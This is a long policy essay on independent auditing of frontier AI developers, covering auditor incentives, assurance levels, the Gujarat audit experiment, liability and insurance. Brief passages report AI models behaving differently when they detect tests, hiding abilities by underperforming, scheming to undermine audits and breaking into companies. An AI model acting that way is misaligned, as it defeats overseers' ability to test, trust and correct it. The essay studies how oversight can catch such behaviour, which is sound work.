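Keller Scholl, a policy researcher, thinks competition would ruin Fathom's scheme. Developers would choose an IVO that certified them quickly and cheaply, and an IVO that did more than the government's minimum would lose business. He compares IVOs to the credit rating agencies, which competed to please the banks that hired them. Customers might not object, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

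Scholl also doubts that punishment would deter lenient auditors, because it tends to come years late and cost them little. He notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after Enron, but he argues that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left.

A regulator could assign auditors to developers at random. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make independent verification organizations (IVOs) invent better tests. He is right about a simple lottery, but the regulator could avoid most of that problem by giving more assignments to auditors whose conclusions held up when a second team attacked the same controls.

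Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, defend IVOs but don't address auditor shopping. They compare IVOs with the present system, in which developers test their own models and decide what to disclose. Anthropic discovered only months later, when it reviewed its records, that its models had broken into three companies, and no outside body had the job of looking. Freedman and Hadfield expect the FRONTIER Act to create an auditing profession outside the developers, and eventually an insurance market that relies on its reports. Their comparison is a good argument that even mediocre auditors could improve on having none, but the argument is weaker if a lenient certificate makes customers or regulators stop asking questions.

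Insurers could be part of an answer to Scholl, because they have to pay for disasters and so want strict auditors. But they would have less reason to care about losses far above their policy limits.

The scheme's main defence against leniency is the threat of losing a licence. Suppose an IVO has five equally profitable clients, and one will leave unless it gets a certificate it doesn't deserve. Refusing would cost the IVO a fifth of its business, while losing its licence would cost it everything. It is therefore better off refusing only if it has more than a 20% chance of losing its licence for issuing the certificate. With two clients, the chance would have to be above 50%, and with only one, the threat wouldn't deter the IVO at all, because refusing would already cost it all its business. There are so few large AI developers that most IVOs would have few clients. The threat of losing a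 licence would therefore be a weak deterrent unless the government checked IVOs' work often or could also fine them.

The enacted laws meet few of the conditions in Hadfield and Clark's model. Illinois requires audits, but developers set their own thresholds and auditors need no licence. California will register auditors and can end an independent verification organization's designation, but it requires no audits and sets no safety outcomes. The FRONTIER Act would come closest because it would combine compulsory assessment, federal licences and a test of acceptable risk.

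Scholl's assumptions are better supported. Under the Illinois law, a developer picks and pays its auditor and can replace it every year. The law lets the state fine the developer but not the auditor. A California auditor could lose its registration, but the state investigates when someone reports a violation, and few people outside the developer would know enough to report a careless audit before something went wrong.

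## Whether auditors should certify, and who should bear the loss

The case for certifying an AI developer's safety governance rests on four claims: outsiders can't tell whether the developer's statements about safety are true, publishing more information wouldn't be enough to fix that, independent experts with good access could tell, and their opinion would make developers behave more safely. The first two claims hold up well. The third is true of only some parts of safety governance, and the evidence for the fourth comes mostly from other industries.

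Brundage and colleagues make this case most fully. Several of them work for organisations that carry out or promote outside assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, so their employers would gain from more demand for audits. But they are open about what audits can miss.

### Why outsiders can't check for themselves

A customer can test the model a developer sells, but not the one its engineers connected to the internet in March without approval. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which a correct judgement about one part of a company can mislead people about the whole:

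- The company's best-known product may also be its best controlled.
- Someone may change a product's settings after the test.
- Safeguards that work separately may fail together, for example when a user spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking conversations.
- Thieves may steal a model from a poorly guarded research system and run it without the safeguards that protect the public version.

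But many safety claims are too vague to check, even from inside the company. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that OpenAI's first framework called its own risk thresholds "speculative", and that Anthropic's said the company "may" consult outside experts before certain decisions, which is a commitment it can't break. Auditors also can't use common criteria instead, because Brundage and colleagues found none that were both detailed enough and widely accepted.

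Homewood and colleagues suggest that developers replace such clauses with commitments that say what they will do and when, and that reviewers list the promises they couldn't test. The internet-access rule already has roughly the right form, though its definitions still need to be settled. The lack of criteria is a good reason not to ask for a single opinion on all of a developer's safety governance yet, but it is little reason to delay auditing the specific promises.

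Developers could also publish much more than they do. Academics and journalists would check some of it for free, and a developer couldn't replace them for being too strict. But a developer can't safely publish how it protects its models from theft, or exactly which questions about pathogens its filters catch. Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a bad result. An outsider with access to the full text can help at little cost. According to Brundage and colleagues, METR once read the unredacted version of a safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

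Giving outside reviewers access also creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents at listed companies between 2000 and 2020 in which a third party was at fault. That isn't many for two decades, and a developer can reduce the risk by having reviewers read sensitive files on site and logging which files they open.

### What an expert with access can miss

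Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety issues, which the developers then fixed. An auditor who must give an overall opinion has a harder job than these testers, because the opinion also depends on problems that nobody found.

Rare failures are the clearest example, because a clean sample of 59 connections is almost no evidence about a failure that happens once in 10,000 times. Deliberate attacks on the controls give better evidence, but mainly when they succeed. If a testing team gets a model past its internet block in an afternoon, the block is bad, but a hostile government's hackers might still get past a block that the team couldn't beat in a month.

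Engineers in aviation and nuclear power deal with rare disasters partly by studying near misses, and an auditor could do the same. The nine days of unapproved internet access may have harmed nobody, but an auditor can find out whether the developer noticed the lapse, found its cause and fixed it. A developer that does this every time deserves more confidence than one with no recorded lapses, which may not be looking for them.

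Models that behave differently under test are a harder problem, and one that financial auditors don't face when they inspect invoices. Anthropic has warned investors that its models have acted differently when they detected a test, and a model might also do badly on purpose to hide a dangerous ability. Auditors can compare test results with logs of ordinary use, test versions without safeguards, and study what happens inside the model. These methods make concealment harder but don't rule it out. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought models were at least a few months from being able to scheme in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit, and that minimum has now passed.

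Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* concedes that behavioural tests can't guarantee safety, but argues that audits are worthwhile even if they find only some of the flaws. This is a good argument for testing but a much weaker one for certification, because a developer can fix the flaws that an audit finds, while a customer who reads a clean opinion may assume that there are none.

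Rarity and concealment are therefore strong objections to an opinion that a model won't cause a disaster, but much weaker objections to an opinion that staff got approval before connecting each model.

### Whether an opinion changes what companies do

Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. Employees also sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. These findings come from other kinds of company, but they plausibly apply to an AI developer, especially one whose engineers worry more about safety than its product managers do.

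Apollo Research expects developers to be more cautious if failing an audit would hurt their finances or reputation. It also thinks auditors' recommendations need a regulator's authority behind them. Without that, a developer could read an adverse report and launch the model anyway.

An audit could also make conduct worse. A developer that knows the auditor's tests can train its models to pass them. A hospital that trusts a certificate may drop one of its own checks, and most readers won't notice that the opinion covers only one rule. Financial auditors have struggled for decades with people who think a clean opinion means there is no fraud. Auditors can describe the scope on the first page, but a developer's sales staff will probably shorten that description to "independently certified".

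When such trust fails, careful companies suffer too. In 2008 contaminated baby formula put thousands of Chinese infants in hospital. Brundage and colleagues note that many Chinese consumers distrusted domestic milk products for at least a decade afterwards. A disaster at one certified AI developer could similarly discredit every auditor in the field, so careful auditors have a reason to want careless ones excluded.

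The expiring certificates that Brundage and colleagues propose would only partly solve the problem of outdated opinions. A certificate for the internet-access rule might lapse when the developer replaced its blocking software. This would help a customer who checks the certificate daily, but not a bank that has already made a five-year loan. If certificates lapsed every fortnight, customers would also learn to ignore the lapses. Auditors would do better to certify governance and leave fast-changing behaviour to published test results.

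### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) show how much an auditor has taken on trust. The table gives their January 2026 estimates. They call the costs very uncertain, and their dates for the upper two levels assumed that heavy investment would begin soon.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor assumes | What the auditor might conclude | When feasible |
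|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's statements are largely true | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The areas sampled are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The company's own tests gave the results it reported, and it followed its release procedure | Early to mid-2026 |
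| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried hard to evade them | Possibly late 2027 |

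At the first level, the auditor tests one system and reads a few internal documents. This can reveal an obviously dangerous capability or a safeguard that plainly doesn't work, but not whether staff follow the documents. For example, an auditor who read the internet-access rule and interviewed the head of safety might never hear about the model in March.

At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, reads records of decisions and interviews staff from several departments. The auditor also checks that the tested model is the one customers are using. This would probably be enough for an opinion on the internet-access rule. Brundage and colleagues treat it as the equivalent of reasonable assurance in financial auditing. The comparison is generous, because a financial auditor must plan the work to detect material fraud as well as honest mistakes, while an auditor at AAL-2 assumes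 that the company isn't trying to deceive anyone.

The third level, AAL-3, depends on compute accounting, which means checking a company's declared training runs against what its chips have been doing. The auditor may look at anything and follows major decisions as they happen, and someone other than the developer must pay.

AAL-4 borrows from arms-control inspections. Several separately chosen teams would make short-notice visits, examine samples of the hardware for tampering and rely on records that nobody can secretly alter. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as checking a safety agreement between the United States and China. An ordinary customer doesn't need this much assurance, and a lender probably wouldn't pay for it.

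Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI resembles AAL-2 in length and partly in access, but it covers alignment rather than the whole company. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic offers longer and possibly deeper access, but Accenture's other work for Anthropic crosses the strict boundary that Brundage and colleagues want between auditing and consulting.

The cost estimates appear to leave out the auditor's legal risk. In the earlier example, a large firm with a $500 million liability cap expected to pay $2.5 million in damages, more than twice the starting price of an AAL-2 audit. If auditors started giving opinions that outsiders could sue over, the legal risk could easily cost more than the audit work.

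### Checking a developer against its own promises

Homewood and colleagues propose a narrower service, a review of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. It excludes what they call an adequacy review, which would assess whether the framework is any good. They avoid the word "audit" because it suggests a more formal process and more assurance. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning reviews of whether they follow their frameworks.

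The reviewer first has to turn the framework into testable criteria. The cheapest way is to grade each promise as written, but two reviewers may read the same promise differently. Another way is to rate the maturity of each of the company's processes, from improvised to excellent. This encourages improvement but is expensive, and readers may not know how to use a score of three out of five.

The method closest to financial auditing is to break each promise into an objective and a set of controls. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, a company has promised to keep its safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) accurate after release. The controls might include two named employees who monitor it, a quarterly threat review and a meeting after each launch. The reviewer can answer yes or no for each control. For the internet-access rule, the controls would be the capability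 test, the written approval and the software block.

Homewood and colleagues also compare six kinds of firm that could do the work. They rate the four largest accounting firms low on knowledge of AI and high on everything else. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo know AI well but have no experience of compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour pairing an accounting firm with an evaluator or other experts. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but the conclusion is sensible, since few accountants can tell whether a capability test was any good.

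The quality of a review depends heavily on its terms. In the "minimalist" version, an accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the developer announces that a review took place but delays nothing, whatever the result. Such a review would tell customers almost nothing. In the "comprehensive" version, the reviewers also examine logs and test systems, and the developer publishes a summary every year and postpones certain actions until it complies in key areas. In either case, the developer could truthfully say that it had commissioned a third-party review.

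A compliance review suits an auditor who fears lawsuits, because the criteria are written down and the events being reviewed have already happened. But it can't expose a useless threshold, and it gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that failed on the internet-access rule this year could replace "written approval" with "appropriate review" next year and pass. Reviewers could discourage this by publishing a list of promises the developer has dropped or weakened since the last review.

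Auditors could catch a useless threshold if they had outside standards to apply. Until they have them, they could give an opinion on whether the developer complied with its framework, and a separate, openly tentative report on whether the framework is adequate. This would inform readers about both questions without the auditor vouching for a judgement that experts still dispute.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

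Some of the best evidence on how to improve audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement.

Factories in the control group went on choosing and paying their auditors. In the treatment group, as Duflo and colleagues describe, each factory was randomly assigned an auditor, a central fund paid the auditor's fee, and a second team checked a random sample of the auditors' work.

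The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. Under the new system they reported more truthfully and passed far fewer factories falsely. According to Harvard Business School's summary for managers, audits were 80% more likely to give a falsely favorable picture when the factory had selected and paid the auditor. The more truthful reports also led the factories with reformed audits to improve their performance.

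The experiment supports the claim that audits can change what companies do when auditors have reason to tell the truth. It also suggests that much of the false reporting came from bad incentives rather than a lack of skill. The reform changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked them, without relying on lawsuits.

Because all three changes took effect together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Random checks might have produced most of the effect even if the factories had still paid the auditors. This matters to a regulator that can fund only one reform.

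Pollution is also easier to audit than safety governance, because it has a numerical limit and a second team can measure emissions from the same chimney. A second team could check the internet-access rule almost as easily if the developer had to preserve its logs. To repeat a test of a model, the team would need an exact copy of the model and its settings, because the developer may have changed both within weeks. The team couldn't check a judgement about whether a risk was acceptable by repeating a test, but it could see whether another competent person agreed.

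Random assignment would also be harder because there are only a few large AI developers. An auditor sent to OpenAI one year and Anthropic the next would learn a lot that each company wants to hide from the other. A regulator could let each developer reject one name from a list of qualified auditors, then choose at random from the rest. This would protect secrets reasonably well without letting the developer choose a sympathetic auditor.

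Central payment is the easiest of the three reforms to copy. Brundage and colleagues list possible sources of money, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and payments from large business users. They don't recommend any one of these because there is so little evidence beyond studies like the one in Gujarat, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. Under the Illinois law, developers pay their own auditors, as the firms in Gujarat's control group did.

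### Who would check the auditors

Random checks like Gujarat's need somebody to run them, and for AI, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work, and it could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. A government would approve the standards, but the body could pay higher salaries than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI developers for staff.

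The body's most useful power would be to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If two auditors often reached different conclusions from the same evidence, readers would learn that the opinions were unreliable before a disaster happened. The comparison would also show which questions auditors can answer consistently. They would probably agree on whether twelve approvals came in time, and disagree much more about whether the safety team had enough influence.

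Inspecting auditors would partly replace suing them, which is possible only after someone has suffered a loss. It would also produce the clear standards that courts lack. A judge deciding whether an auditor should have tried a particular attack could look at what inspectors expected of other auditors that year.

Brundage and colleagues want many of the body's board members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries, so that neither industry controls it. They also suggest that several governments share the power to appoint and remove members. Sharing this power looks particularly important after the upheaval at the PCAOB in 2025 and 2026. It would be difficult to negotiate, though, because the American government may not want foreign governments to have a say over who inspects its leading companies.

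Creating such a body would probably require legislation. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of audit quality and to publish the results. Such studies would be a useful start, but a research group without legal powers can't make a developer hand over its logs, so it would mostly have to judge auditors by what they chose to publish.

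### Six ways to share the loss

Inspections won't catch every careless audit, so someone still has to bear the loss when a certified developer fails. If the developer can pay, its victims may not need the auditor's money, so the rules on auditors matter most when the damage bankrupts the developer. The table assumes that $5 billion in damage has bankrupted the developer and that the auditor was careless but honest.

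| Rule for the auditor | Who accepts the work? | Who takes care? | Who goes uncompensated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | Firms with little to lose; large firms only for a very high fee | A large firm, if one accepts | Almost everyone, if the auditor is small |
| A cap | Large firms as well as small ones | Auditors, but less than the damage would justify | Victims, above the cap |
| Proportionate liability | Large firms, if they trust courts to set fair shares | Auditors, if courts give careful ones smaller shares | Victims, for the bankrupt developer's share |
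| A safe harbour for auditors who follow standards | Most firms that can meet the standards | Auditors, as far as the standards require | Victims of anything the standards missed |
| Compulsory insurance | Firms that an insurer will cover | Auditors, if carelessness raises their premiums | Victims, above the policy limit |
| A public backstop | Most firms | Auditors, if they still pay part of the loss | Few victims, but taxpayers pay |

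Full liability may not be best for victims, because it could deter auditors from taking on the systems that most need an outside assessment. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to turn down the riskiest systems if they could face claims out of proportion to their fees and their part in the harm.

A cap brings the large firms back but leaves them with too little reason to do extra work. Proportionate liability could do better because care can reduce both the auditor's chance of being liable and the share of the loss a court assigns to it. In the earlier example, $3 million of extra work cut the chance of liability from 0.5% to 0.3%. Suppose a court would also assign the auditor 20% of the $5 billion loss if it skipped that work but only 10% if it did it. The extra work would then reduce expected damages from $5 million to $1.5 million, so it would pay for itself, which it didn't under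 the $500 million cap.

This result depends on courts being able to distinguish a careful auditor from a careless one. After thousands of deaths, a jury might assign 20% of the fault to any auditor that had signed. The auditor also needs enough money to pay its share, which would be $1 billion if it had been careless.

A safe harbour for auditors who followed recognised standards would address the worry about juries. Brundage and colleagues support targeted safe harbours, provided that at least one of the developer and the auditor remains liable. A law that protected certified developers, as the first version of California's SB 813 would have done, could leave neither liable if it also protected their auditors.

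Legislatures could create a much narrower safe harbour now. An auditor may also fear that the developer will sue over an honest but damaging report, for example because its share price fell. Protecting the auditor from such suits would take nothing from victims and would make adverse opinions easier to give. The safe harbour should not cover an auditor that leaks secrets or invents a finding.

Compulsory insurance can cover damages that an auditor with only $50 million could not pay itself. If every auditor had to carry $500 million of cover, a small evaluator could still do the work, but only if it could persuade an insurer that it was careful. The insurer could inspect its methods, charge more after a bad audit and make it pay the first part of any claim. Without these measures, insurance would make auditors less careful, because the insurer would pay for their mistakes.

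Under a public backstop, the government pays for losses above a set amount. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is a partial model from the American nuclear industry. Reactor operators buy private insurance and then share a much larger second layer of losses among themselves. Congress decides what to do about losses beyond that. The cover extends to others who may be liable for an accident, including suppliers. A similar scheme for AI could make developers pay into a common fund that also covered their auditors. Each developer would then have a reason to care about the others' safety, since they would all share the losses from one company's disaster.

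A backstop compensates more victims than the other rules do, but it could make developers and auditors careless. The government could limit this by recovering money from anyone who was reckless. It could also refuse to cover a developer that hadn't passed a strict audit, though it would then have to decide whether to leave that developer's victims with nothing.

Proportionate liability with compulsory insurance looks like the best starting point, as long as the developer remains liable for the whole loss. This arrangement attracts auditors with something to lose, gives them a reason to be careful, and guarantees some money to pay claims. A public fund would have to cover the largest disasters, because no auditor or insurer could.

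### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI, while others have begun to offer AI-specific policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Those exclusions apply to general liability policies, but an auditor would depend mainly on professional liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad AI exclusion for that type of cover in 2025. If that wording became common, a law requiring auditors to have insurance could leave developers with no auditor to hire.

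Insurers sometimes need a government's approval to use an exclusion. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject these requests quickly, because companies can't buy cover for a gap they don't know they have. They also want government contracts to require AI developers to have explicit cover for AI risks.

Insurers want reliable information about a developer before they cover it, and an auditor could supply that information, but the auditor wants insurance before it signs. Early insurance against cyberattacks had a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues say that the market struggled until standard security assessments gave insurers enough data. AI auditors and insurers may be able to solve the problem by starting with small policies and reports that give findings but no opinion, then raising the coverage limits as both sides learn.

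If this worked, the public could use insurance premiums as a rough, regularly updated measure of risk. A developer whose premium doubled after an audit would have to explain why.

However, insurers may be unable to price the risks that matter most. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to suit everyday risks from using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most capable models. An insurer can estimate how often an AI agent will delete a customer's files, because this happens often enough to produce data, but there is no comparable record for biological attacks. An auditor of safety governance mainly needs cover for rare disasters, which insurers will be most reluctant to provide.

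### Terms an accounting firm might accept

The largest accounting firms could pay substantial claims and have long experience of confidential work, but Homewood and colleagues think these firms may not want the job. A handful of AI developers would bring in little money compared with the firms' existing business, and a single disaster could damage the reputation that thousands of other clients pay for.

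The AICPA's attestation standards already set some of the terms, including the need for suitable written criteria. Judging by how these firms handle other legal risks, they would probably also want to give an opinion only on whether the developer followed a few specific rules over a past period, name the people entitled to rely on it, and agree a limit on what the developer could claim from them. If independence rules stopped a firm from accepting an indemnity, it might ask for a higher fee or a legal cap on its liability instead.

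On such terms, a firm might sign an opinion that the developer approved every connection in time during 2027, apart from one that lasted nine days. A lender or an insurer could use that opinion, but the public would learn little from it about the chance of a disaster, so developers would also need to publish evaluators' findings.

The accounting firm would also have to settle who pays for a technical mistake. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit and subcontract to specialists. Suppose the firm hired a small evaluator to test which models were above the capability level, and the evaluator missed one. The contract could require the evaluator to cover the resulting loss, but the evaluator would go bankrupt long before it had paid. The firm would in effect be insuring the evaluator's work, so it would want to check that work closely or find an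 insurer that could.
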